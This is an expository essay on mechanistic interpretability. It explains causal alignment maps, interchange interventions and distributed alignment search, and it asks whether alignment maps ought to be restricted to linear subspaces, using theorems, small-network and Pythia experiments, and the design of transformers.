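# Arguments for restricting causal alignment maps to linear subspaces

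## What an alignment map is and how a linear one is fitted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. Researchers often state a finding as an algorithm, a short procedure that a person can follow and that the network is supposed to carry out. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is true. Roughly, the network carries out the algorithm if a change inside the network has the same effect on the output as the matching change inside the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory in a general form and treats many interpretability methods as special cases of it.

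An alignment map specifies which parts of the network correspond to which steps of the algorithm, so that a change to one can be matched with a change to the other. Nearly all published work is limited to linear alignment maps, although the theory does not require this, and the choice affects how much evidence a successful match provides.

### Hidden states and algorithms

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and outputs a new list. This new list is the layer's hidden state, written h, a vector of d real numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one such vector for every token position. Every layer adds its output to these vectors, so each vector is a running total, known as the residual stream.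 Choosing a layer and a position divides the network into a part that computes h from the input and a part that computes the output from h. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer this way to treat it as a causal graph.

An algorithm can be written as a causal model by listing its variables and the rule that computes each one from the others. The standard example is a task from developmental psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs contain equal objects or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are "true", and (A, B, C, C) is "false". One algorithm computes L, whether the first two objects are equal, and R, whether the last two are equal, then answers "true" if L and R have the same value. L and R are its high-level variables, the intermediate quantities between input and output. Another algorithm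 copies the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. Both algorithms answer every input correctly, so the network's answers alone cannot show which one, if either, it implements.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers tell such algorithms apart by changing an intermediate value during the computation. For example, the base input, which the algorithm runs on, might be (A, A, B, B), and the source input, which supplies the replacement value, might be (A, B, C, D). L and R are both true on the base, and L is false on the source. If the algorithm runs on the base with L replaced by its value from the source, L becomes false and R stays true, so the answer is "false", which neither input gives on its own.

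The same operation on a network is called an interchange intervention or, in many papers, activation patching. The researcher runs the network on the source input and records the hidden state at the chosen layer. The researcher then runs the network on the base input up to that layer, replaces the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds L with the same part from the source, and lets the network finish. If the network now answers "false", it has behaved as the algorithm predicts.

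One agreement proves little, so researchers repeat the intervention over many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. When source and base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. For a question with two equally frequent answers, guessing yields about 50%. A high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs tested, but *PLOT* (2026) notes that it does not by itself establish that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

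### The alignment map and the value map

All of this assumes that one knows which part of the hidden state to swap. Early work searched for groups of neurons to swap, but a single neuron often helps represent several concepts, so no group of neurons represents only L. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives this as the reason for making the swap in other coordinates.

An alignment map, written φ, is an invertible function that re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates, d numbers in and d numbers out. The researcher divides the new coordinates into blocks: one block for each high-level variable, and usually a remainder that belongs to none. The swap then takes place in the new coordinates. Write h_b for the base's hidden state and h_s for the source's. The edited hidden state is

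h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h_b) with one block replaced by the same block of φ(h_s) ).

Because φ is invertible, it loses no information, and everything outside the block passes through unchanged. The term "alignment map" comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). Other papers use the terms "bijective translation", "featurizer" or "rotation" for the same object or a special case of it.

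A complete account also needs a value map, a function that assigns a value of the high-level variable to each setting of its block. For example, it might assign "true" to L whenever the block's single coordinate is positive. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, shows how to build a value map by running an input through both the network and the algorithm, then assigning to the block's setting the value the variable takes in the algorithm. If two inputs produce the same setting but different values, the proposed match has failed. Researchers seldom write the value map down, because a swap requires only the block and the score requires only the final outputs, whose meaning is already known.

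### A worked example

Let x and y each be plus or minus 1, and let the algorithm answer whether they are equal, so that the correct output is the product xy. Suppose a network with two neurons stores the pair as

h = (x + y, x − y)/√2.

Its second half can recover the answer exactly, since (h₁² − h₂²)/2 = xy. Both neurons depend on both variables.

With base (1, 1) and source (−1, 1), the hidden states are (√2, 0) and (0, −√2). When the algorithm takes x from the source, it has x = −1 and y = 1 and outputs −1. Replacing the base's first neuron with the source's instead gives h = (0, 0), which corresponds to x = 0 and y = 0. Neither variable can take the value 0, and the output is 0, halfway between the two answers.

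Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and flipping the second one gives the coordinates (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which equal x and y. Without the flip, the second coordinate would be −y, which would work as well. In the new coordinates the base is (1, 1) and the source is (−1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (−1, 1), as the algorithm requires. Converting back gives h = (0, −√2), and the network outputs −1.

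This pair is a lenient test because base and source share y, so copying the source's entire hidden state would also have passed. A source of (−1, −1) gives a stricter test, again requiring x = −1 and y = 1. Swapping the first neuron now changes y along with x, and swapping the second changes nothing, so the network outputs 1 in both cases. The rotated swap still produces the required result.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a network for the logical "and" whose weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees. The network classifies all four inputs correctly, yet swapping in its first neuron's value from another input can produce "false" where the algorithm gives "true". After a rotation of 20 degrees the other way, every swap gives the same output as the algorithm. A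 researcher who tried only single neurons would therefore reject an algorithm that the network does carry out.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the angle in advance, and the hidden state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The same 2023 paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), now the standard method, which learns the rotation from examples. DAS searches among orthogonal maps, which are linear maps that preserve lengths and angles (rotations, possibly with a reflection). It works as follows.

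1. Take a network that already performs the task well, and write down an algorithm with its high-level variables.
2. Choose where to look (a layer and, in a transformer, a token position) and how many dimensions k the variable's block will have. Training does not adjust these choices, so researchers usually repeat the search over several layers and sizes.
3. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm with the swap and record its output as the label.
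4. Start from some orthogonal matrix, perform the swap in the network on each pair, and compare the network's output with the label. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the error. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.
5. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

The error that step 4 reduces is the cross-entropy loss

loss = − Σ log p(label | base input, hidden state replaced by h′),

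where the sum runs over the training pairs and p is the probability that the network assigns to the label after the swap. The gradient passes back through the frozen second half of the network to the matrix. Freezing matters because a network free to change could learn the algorithm during the test. When an algorithm has several variables, a single intervention can also fill several blocks at once, each from a different source.

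The swap takes a simple form here. Let U be the d × k matrix whose columns are the block's k directions, all of length one and perpendicular to one another. Then

h′ = h_b + U Uᵀ (h_s − h_b).

The formula takes the difference between the two hidden states, keeps only the part that lies in the block's subspace, and adds that part to the base. The other d − k directions do not appear in the formula, so there is no need to learn them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore trains only the k columns, as does *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

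On the four-object task, Geiger and colleagues trained a small three-layer network and ran DAS on each layer. For the algorithm with both L and R, IIA in the first layer reached 1.00 in a network with 16 neurons per layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the arrangement of single neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73, so DAS found a variable that the neuron search had missed. It found no such variable for the rival algorithm that copies the first object, where IIA stayed near chance (0.5) in every layer. These scores come from the training pairs and the best of three runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. Sutter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with held-out pairs and ten runs, and saw the same pattern with orthogonal maps, including a sharp fall in IIA by the third layer.

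### The ladder of map classes

Orthogonal maps are one rung on a ladder. Each class in the table contains all the maps in the classes above it.

| Class of map | What a variable's block can be | What this assumes about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A group of neurons | Concepts line up with individual neurons |
| Orthogonal | A subspace perpendicular to the other blocks | Concepts occupy perpendicular linear subspaces |
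| Invertible linear | A subspace at any angle to the other blocks | Concepts occupy linear subspaces |
| Any invertible map | A set of curved coordinates | The information is present in some form |

The simplest alignment map leaves the hidden state as it is, so researchers only choose which neurons belong to which block. Because this choice is discrete, they search by trial. Geiger and colleagues slid a window along the layer, while Sutter and colleagues added neurons one at a time, at each step keeping the one that reduced the loss most. This approach assumes the privileged bases hypothesis, the view that neurons are the natural axes for a network's information.

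The two linear classes rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which has several versions and claims that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces. An oblique map, unlike an orthogonal one, need not preserve angles, so it can give a feature different reading and writing vectors. The reading vector is the set of weights whose product with the hidden state recovers the feature's value, and the writing vector is the direction the feature adds to the hidden state. With an orthogonal map and a one-dimensional block, both lie along the same line. Letting them point in different directions matters if a network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), because it then cannot keep them all perpendicular. Papers often use "linear" to mean only orthogonal maps. For example, the linear maps of Sutter and colleagues are orthogonal matrices.

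The most flexible maps are non-linear, and researchers build them from neural networks that are invertible by design. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible residual network, which splits the vector into two halves, a and b, and replaces a with a + F(b), where F can be any function. Subtracting F(b) undoes the step, so the network is invertible however complicated F is. Alternating which half is updated over several layers makes the map very flexible. Training works as in DAS. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) likewise fits an invertible non-linear map by swapping coordinates between the hidden states of contrasting prompts.

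Moving to a richer class of maps can raise the best attainable fit to the training pairs but never lower it, because the richer class includes every map in the simpler ones. A higher IIA from a richer class is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the class describes the network better.

### What the linear restriction excludes

A linear alignment map splits the space of hidden states into subspaces, one for each variable plus a remainder, so that every hidden state is a sum of one component from each. Each variable must depend only on its own component, and exchanging that component must leave the other variables unchanged. The values can be arranged in any way within the subspace, so a variable's value need not grow steadily along a straight line.

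Suppose a network stores the month as twelve points on a circle in a plane. No single direction holds the month, and a value map that reads it has to compute an angle, which is a nonlinear operation. A linear alignment map with a two-dimensional block still passes the test, because the swap copies both coordinates in the plane, provided the rest of the hidden state does not interfere with that plane.

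This holds for any shape of code. If a linear map is followed by an invertible recoding D inside the variable's block, however non-linear, a swap inserts the source's block as D(s), and undoing the map turns it back into s. The edited hidden state is the same as it would be without D for every pair, so IIA is the same too. Non-linearity within a block therefore adds nothing to what a swap can do. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove more generally that, for interventions on whole blocks, any invertible change inside the blocks, linear or not, preserves every abstraction built on them. A change that mixes coordinates from different blocks breaks at least one abstraction, though a particular one may survive.

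The restriction does rule out a code in which the location of one variable depends on the value of another. Let x and y again be plus or minus 1, but let the network store h = (x, xy). To change y alone, we flip the second neuron only if the new y differs from the old one. No linear map with separate blocks for x and y can do this. When base and source share the same y but differ in x, swapping y must change nothing, so the block for y must map the difference between their hidden states to zero. That difference lies along (1, 1) for y = 1 and along (1, −1) for y = −1. These directions span the plane, so the block would map every hidden state to zero and swapping it would never change anything. A non-linear map that multiplies the two neurons recovers y, because x · xy = y.

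The same network passes if the algorithm's variables are x and the product xy, since each already has its own neuron. Whether a linear map fails therefore depends on which variables are proposed. A failure may mean that the network encodes those variables nonlinearly, or that it computes with different ones.

The definitions of causal abstraction do not require alignment maps to be linear. Beckers and Halpern (2019) require each variable of the algorithm to depend on its own set of neurons, but the function can take any form. *Causal Abstraction* first allows any invertible change of coordinates in its general theory, and Geiger and colleagues explain that they were reluctant to build in the linear representation hypothesis. They argue that rotations will be enough if the hypothesis is correct, and that otherwise some variables will be found only with non-linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction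 Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a system as implementing an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of translations, which might be the linear functions or all functions.

The 2023 description of DAS defines the swap for any invertible function and then narrows to rotations, noting that non-linear maps would also work but are harder to implement efficiently. A principled reason for staying linear came later, when Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps for that reason, arguing that a successful match shows less when the map is non-linear. It adds the practical reason that a linear edit is a projection, so its size can be compared with the shifts that ordinary swaps produce.

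## Why the class of maps has to be limited

If any invertible function may serve as an alignment map, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. Sutter and colleagues proved this under five assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. For each algorithm, some map makes every interchange intervention give the output that the algorithm predicts. The same network then matches both an algorithm that compares two pairs of objects and one that merely copies the first object, so a perfect IIA gives no reason to prefer either.

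### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns swaps in which the inserted values come from actual inputs, as they do in practice. It assumes the following.

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. Texts qualify, because they are finite strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and so do digital images. Inputs made of arbitrary real numbers do not.
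2. At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states (the network is injective), so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that leads the network to produce it, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, in an order that respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
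5. The network answers every input correctly.

Sutter and colleagues proved that different inputs never share a hidden state in transformers with random initial weights, even though several operations inside a transformer can discard information. Their proof takes the hidden states at all token positions together, but researchers usually intervene on a trained model at a single position, which requires a stronger result. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, both at initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. Two prompts can share a hidden state there only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, and the set of such weights has zero volume in the space of possible weights. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability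 of selecting them, and gradient descent does not move the weights into that set. The same researchers ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the last token's hidden state at every layer. These proofs treat weights and activations as exact numbers, so coarse rounding could still produce collisions.

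The assumption about outputs can fail in principle. A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than the dimension of its hidden state, so some tokens might never get the highest probability for any hidden state. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that found this rare in practice.

The proof requires the network to be correct only to handle swaps between identical inputs. Such a swap changes nothing, so no alignment map can correct the network's ordinary answer if it is wrong. The map has much more freedom on pairs of different inputs, which is why even a network that cannot do the task can reach a high IIA.

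### A map that works as a lookup table

The proof constructs a map that acts as a lookup table. Since each input has its own hidden state, the map can give every hidden state a code in which each coordinate by itself identifies the input. After a swap, the swapped coordinates identify the source and the rest identify the base. No ordinary input has such a mixed code, so the inverse of the map can send it to any hidden state not already in use. The algorithm determines the correct output for this base and source. Infinitely many hidden states lead to that output, because a small enough change to one of them does not alter the network's answer. The inverse sends each mixed code to a different one of these states, so the network produces the required output. Because no two codes share a state, the map stays invertible.

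The two-neuron network from the earlier worked example shows that the construction doesn't use the way a network stores its variables. The network stores x and y, each plus or minus 1, as (x + y, x − y)/√2 and outputs their product. Suppose its four inputs are numbered from 1 to 4 and input i has the code (i, i). Replacing the first coordinate of input i's code with that of input j gives (j, i), and there are twelve such codes with i and j different. If the variable is x, six of the twelve must lead to the output 1 and six to −1. The output is positive whenever the first neuron is larger in absolute value than the second, so infinitely many hidden states lead to each output. Each code can therefore be assigned a state that gives the required output, which brings IIA to 100%. The same method also gives 100% if the variable is y or the finished product xy, because six codes must again lead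 to each output, though not the same six.

A linear map cannot store such a table. Under an orthogonal map, the change a swap makes depends only on h_s − h_b, so two pairs of inputs with the same h_s − h_b receive the same change. Choosing an eight-dimensional subspace in a layer of 16 neurons means setting 64 numbers, and the same 64 numbers have to give the right result for every pair of inputs, which may be impossible.

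### Tests on small networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent may not find one from examples, and the map may not work on pairs outside the training set. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested both, starting with the four-object task. Each object was a list of four real numbers, so the assumption of countable inputs does not strictly hold here. The network, a perceptron (a plain network without attention), again had three layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. For each algorithm, the researchers fitted maps on 1.28 million interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 others. Their main non-linear map was a reversible residual network with ten layers.

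With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that uses both L and R fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original experiment, and so did IIA for the algorithm that uses only L. A researcher would naturally conclude that the network works out the equalities early and has merged them into an answer by the third layer. With non-linear maps, however, IIA was close to its maximum in all three layers.

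In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. These networks had learned nothing about equality, so the maps must have supplied much of the computation. The same could be true of the non-linear maps that score highly in the trained network's third layer. Their score is therefore weak evidence that the layer still holds L and R in a form that linear maps miss.

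Non-linear maps fitted the two equality algorithms well, but their IIA stayed near 50% for the algorithm that copies the first object. Sutter and colleagues found that, with the full training set, the non-linear map could not exceed 55% even on the pairs it was trained on. With only 1,000 training pairs it exceeded 99% on those pairs, so it could memorise a small set but not a large one. The hidden states were all distinct, as the theorem requires, but some were extremely close together. In the third layer, the closest states from inputs with the same L and R were about 0.0003 apart, against 0.015 for inputs that differed in L or R. Only minute differences encoded the identity of the first object, so the map would have had to separate nearly identical states. Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take such failures as a sign of how contrived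 the required maps are.

None of these results shows which algorithm the perceptron really used. For that, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow a known algorithm. The input was three pairs of objects. Write E₁, E₂ and E₃ for whether the objects in each pair are equal. The correct answer is

(E₁ and E₂) or (E₂ and E₃), which is the same as E₂ and (E₁ or E₃).

One algorithm computes the two brackets on the left and joins them with "or". The other computes E₂ and the bracket on the right and joins them with "and". The researchers trained a separate set of networks to follow each algorithm. During training, they swapped neurons in the second layer and corrected the network whenever its output differed from the algorithm's.

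With linear maps, the algorithm each network was trained to follow had a perfect IIA in that layer, while the rival had about 0.75 in the first set of networks and about 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms had perfect or almost perfect IIA in both sets. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that linear maps can rule out a wrong algorithm when more flexible maps do not. However, the setup favored linear maps, because training placed each variable in its own group of neurons, which is a linear encoding by construction. The experiment therefore did not test whether linear maps would also rule out a correct algorithm whose variables the network encodes non-linearly.

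### Tests on language models

Sutter and colleagues repeated the comparison on indirect object identification, a standard task in interpretability research. A short text introduces two people and says that one gave something to the other, but stops before the recipient's name. If the text introduces Juana and Kristi and then says that Kristi gave the mango to someone, the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. A swap that changes this variable should therefore switch the model's prediction to the other name in the base text.

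The researchers used four models from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many points in training. The models ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. The researchers intervened at the middle layer, using a block of half the hidden state's dimensions.

Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% with non-linear maps in randomly initialised models of all four sizes, which had not yet learned any language. This result does not carry over to names absent from the map's training data. The non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million models, which fail at the task, but the alignment was weaker than with the untrained models. The researchers suggest that the hidden states of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training,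 which makes the information the map needs harder to reach.

The 410-million model shows how the result depends on the map. It begins to do the task at around training step 3,000.

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy and approaches 100% only in the fully trained model |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Reaches 100% as training advances |
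| Non-linear, four layers | Close to 100% for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, eight layers | Close to 100% at every step, including before training |

A failed search with a non-linear map is also hard to interpret. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five separately trained copies of the 410-million-parameter model, one copy had learned the task, but they could not align it even with a non-linear map. They suspect they had not tuned the map's training well enough. In another run, on an untrained 31-million-parameter model, the error stayed flat for thousands of steps before dropping suddenly, so anyone who stopped early would have recorded a failure.

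### What follows from the ability to fail

These results give a first argument for linear maps. A test supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the result would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. In the language of probability,

odds after the test = odds before × P(high IIA | the network uses the algorithm) / P(high IIA | it does not).

Under the theorem's assumptions, a perfect search over unrestricted maps succeeds with probability 1 whether or not the network implements the algorithm, so a success doesn't change the odds that it does. Linear maps fail on some networks and algorithms, as the rival algorithms in the three-pair task show. Success is therefore less than certain when the network doesn't implement the algorithm, and finding a linear map that works can raise the odds.

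The argument establishes that the class of maps needs a limit, but not that the limit must be linearity, because many other limits would also allow a test to fail. One could, for example, permit non-linear maps with only one or two layers, which matched the 410-million-parameter model perfectly only after some training. Even the ten-layer map failed on the algorithm that copies the first object, at a point where the network had almost erased the information that the algorithm uses, so a limited non-linear map can also be informative.

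A useful limit has to exclude maps that perform the algorithm's computation themselves while keeping those that describe how the network stores its variables. Choosing the limit that makes failure most likely doesn't ensure this. Swapping single neurons is stricter than allowing any rotation, and on the four-object task it rejected an algorithm that a rotation matched perfectly. Telling the two kinds of map apart requires some knowledge of how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues reach the same conclusion and advise deciding case by case.

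In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear IIA rose as the model's ability improved, while the eight-layer map scored near 100% throughout training. Sutter and colleagues write that this pattern inclines one towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. There is good reason to be cautious about using the pattern to justify linear maps. A model that solved the task with a different algorithm would be just as accurate, and a good test should give it a low score, so a score that rises with accuracy is not necessarily detecting the algorithm. The smallest non-linear maps also improved during training, so the pattern is not specific to linear maps.

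Linear IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, too. If the map only exposed a variable the model already used, we would not expect the model to be more accurate with swaps than without them. Sutter and colleagues infer that a linear map may also partly learn the task. A later paper by Sutter and colleagues, *Parasite Features*, shows that linear maps can match a network to an algorithm it does not use. The class of maps therefore has to be limited, but requiring them to be linear is not enough.

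### The reply that control is enough

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but question whether it is a defect, and they place it in an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical object computes almost anything if computing only means that the object's states can be paired with a program's states. David Chalmers and others answered that the pairing must also break the system into parts and respect cause and effect, including what would have happened under other conditions. The theorem revives the problem in a stronger form because its maps meet demands of this kind.

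Geiger and colleagues base their reply on the interventionist view of explanation, which holds that explaining an outcome means identifying what would change it, and so making some control over it possible in principle. An unrestricted alignment map does this completely. For every change that the algorithm describes, the map specifies a change to the network with the matching effect, and one variable can be altered while the others stay the same. Geiger and colleagues therefore accept the match as a genuine, if minimal, case of a network implementing an algorithm, whatever class of maps produced it, but they think it falls short as an explanation.

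They illustrate the gap with a circuit for the four-object task that computes L and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The circuit never computes R, but one can recover R by checking whether L and the answer agree. A non-linear map can therefore match the circuit to the algorithm that computes L and R and then compares them. Changing the algorithm's L requires fixing one part of the circuit and replacing the rule another part follows. This gives perfect control, but many people would deny that the circuit solves the task by comparing L with R. Geiger and colleagues attribute this reluctance to a judgement about what makes a good explanation.

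On their account, a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in untested cases or after further training. Suppose a child solves the four-object task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing two judgements of sameness, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. A lookup table built from shapes and faces doesn't support that prediction, because it can include a pair of arrows only if someone has already worked out the algorithm's answer and added it.

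For the same reason, this control reveals nothing about the steps by which the network normally reaches its answers. In the theorem's construction, the table already contains the algorithm's answer for each pair, and the map only selects a hidden state that leads to it. Anyone who knew which hidden states lead to which outputs could steer the network equally well without referring to the algorithm. The control is real, but it comes from the table and the network's route from hidden state to output.

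The reply changes the standard that a restriction on maps has to meet. If the aim is to predict new behaviour, a restriction is justified when the maps it allows pick out parts that the network uses to handle new inputs. Geiger and colleagues think this may partly justify the focus on linear maps. They also expect that some networks will need more complicated shapes, and that the right restriction may differ between kinds of system and between tasks.

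## Does the architecture favour linear maps?

One argument for linear maps is based on the design of transformers. Every component that uses a hidden state first multiplies it by a matrix, so a linear map divides the state into parts that those components can extract directly. This is a reason to expect those parts to matter on new inputs too, where a contrived map would fail.

### Reading and writing by matrix product

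The standard account of this design comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The running total in the residual stream starts as the token's embedding e, a learned vector that stands for the token. After n attention layers and MLPs (blocks of neurons that work on one position at a time) have added their outputs, it is

h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ.

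Each component only adds to the sum, so what an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Some neurons and attention heads seem to do this.

Three kinds of component read the stream, and each begins with a matrix product (leaving normalisation aside for now):

- An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query W_Q h, a key W_K h and a value W_V h at every position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds it to the stream.
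- An MLP computes W_in h, which gives one number per neuron. It applies a non-linear activation function to each number, multiplies the results by W_out and adds them to the stream.
- The unembedding computes W_U h, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Elhage and colleagues note that such a stream is unusual. Even residual networks for images, the closest widely used design, apply non-linear functions to the stream itself or to what each layer reads from it.

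A swap with a linear map has a simple effect on these readers. Write P for the projection onto the block, which is U Uᵀ for an orthogonal map. A component that reads the edited state through a matrix W then receives

W h′ = W h_b + W P (h_s − h_b).

For example, a reader might have the single row of weights w = (2, −1), with a base state of (1, 3) and a source state of (4, 5). The reader's input is 2 − 3 = −1 on the base and 8 − 5 = 3 on the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives the state (4, 3) and the input 8 − 3 = 5. The formula gives the same answer. The source state minus the base state is (3, 2), and the projection keeps (3, 0). Multiplying this by w gives 6, which raises the input from −1 to 5.

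The change of 6 would be the same for any base and source whose first coordinates differ by 3. With a non-linear map, the same edit can produce different changes for different inputs. In the earlier code h = (x, xy), changing y from 1 to −1 lowers the second neuron by 2 when x = 1 and raises it by 2 when x = −1, so a component that reads this neuron receives opposite changes.

The algebra also shows which connections run through a block. If an earlier MLP writes through W_out, a later one receives that contribution through the product W_in W_out, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. Inserting the projection P gives W_in P W_out, the part of the connection that runs through the block. If this product is close to zero for every pairing of a layer before the intervention with one after it, something other than these connections must explain a high IIA from that block.

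### What a single step can reach

None of this yet implies that the algorithm's variables lie in linear subspaces. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues for that further step on the grounds that linear features are easier for a network to use. A neuron in the next layer can use its weights to select a feature that lies along a direction and respond to it consistently, whereas doing this with a non-linear code generally takes more than one step. The paper adds that a neuron matching its input against a template produces a linear feature anyway, since it fires more strongly the better the match, and that separate directions may help a network to generalise. Neuroscientists use a similar heuristic when they treat information that a linear decoder can recover as easy for another part of the brain to read out.

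*Toy Models of Superposition* also describes what a non-linear code would cost. Two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 can share one dimension through

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where Z is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With Z = 3, x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, this gives t = (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. Multiplying by 3 gives 1.2, whose whole part places x in the middle third of its range and whose fractional part is y. No linear map can swap y alone, because there is only one dimension to swap. A network cannot compute the jumps exactly, but it can approximate them with steep line segments. By the paper's estimate, packing and unpacking the numbers takes about 36 neurons before the scheme beats a linear code, and gradient descent may struggle to find it.

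The researchers therefore expect such codes to be worthwhile, if at all, for saving space when the model carries information through many layers before using it. They say their comparison with superposition in large models rests on intuition. If they are right, the argument is strongest for variables that the next layer uses and weaker for those that only pass through the layer under study.

The step from a linear code to an easy reading also has a gap, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make precise. They separate two properties. Under linear representation, the state is a sum of directions weighted by the features' values,

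h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

Under linear accessibility, each feature also has a weight vector bᵢ whose dot product with h approximates zᵢ with small error. The first condition does not guarantee this one when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose at most k of the m features are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and on the order of k² log m are enough. For fixed m, the number of dimensions needed for linear decoding therefore grows roughly in proportion to k² rather than k. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear decoder, as in an MLP neuron, does not significantly increase the number of features it can handle.

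A linear alignment map requires each variable to be accessible, meaning that the coordinates in the variable's block reveal its value without much interference from other features. Even if a network stores everything as a sum of directions, some variables may not be accessible in this way.

A linear representation is also easy to find if one can choose the features freely. An MLP's output is always a weighted sum of the columns of W_out, with the neurons' activations as the weights, so the stream is linear in those activations by design, whatever they mean. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that whether a code counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. An alignment map doesn't allow this choice, because the algorithm fixes the variables in advance.

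### Matching the analyst's reader to the network's

A more general form of the argument comes from research on probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from a network's frozen hidden states. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, because a complex one may learn the task by itself, while a simple one may miss information that the network can use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the state. The probe then measures how much information about the property that component could extract.

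Their measure is the information about a property A that functions in a class V can extract from a state h:

I_V(h → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | h).

H_V(A | h) is the lowest average surprise about A that any function in V can achieve given h, and H_V(A) is the same quantity without h. If V contains every function, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information. If V contains only the functions that one component can compute, it measures how much information about A that component can extract from h.

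Pimentel and colleagues applied this to grammar in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Their probe had the form of an attention head, with new query and key matrices of the usual size. They converted its attention weights into probabilities for a sentence's syntax tree (which word depends on which). They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far less from an untrained model. Forcing the query and key matrices to be equal, as some earlier probes in effect did, lowered the best result to 23 bits. The probe that was more restricted than a real attention head therefore underestimated how much information such a head could extract.

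However, when the researchers tested BERT's own attention heads, none produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. A head of that form could have used the information, but the experiment did not show that any did.

The principle supports linear probes only where the component that reads the representation is linear. The unembedding is a matrix product followed by a softmax, and Pimentel and colleagues note that in this case the principle coincides with the older rule that probes should be linear. An attention head multiplies two linear projections of the representation together, and an MLP applies non-linear functions to linear projections, so a probe that matched either component would do the same. If the component is taken to be everything after the chosen layer, the principle allows a deep non-linear probe and hardly limits the analyst.

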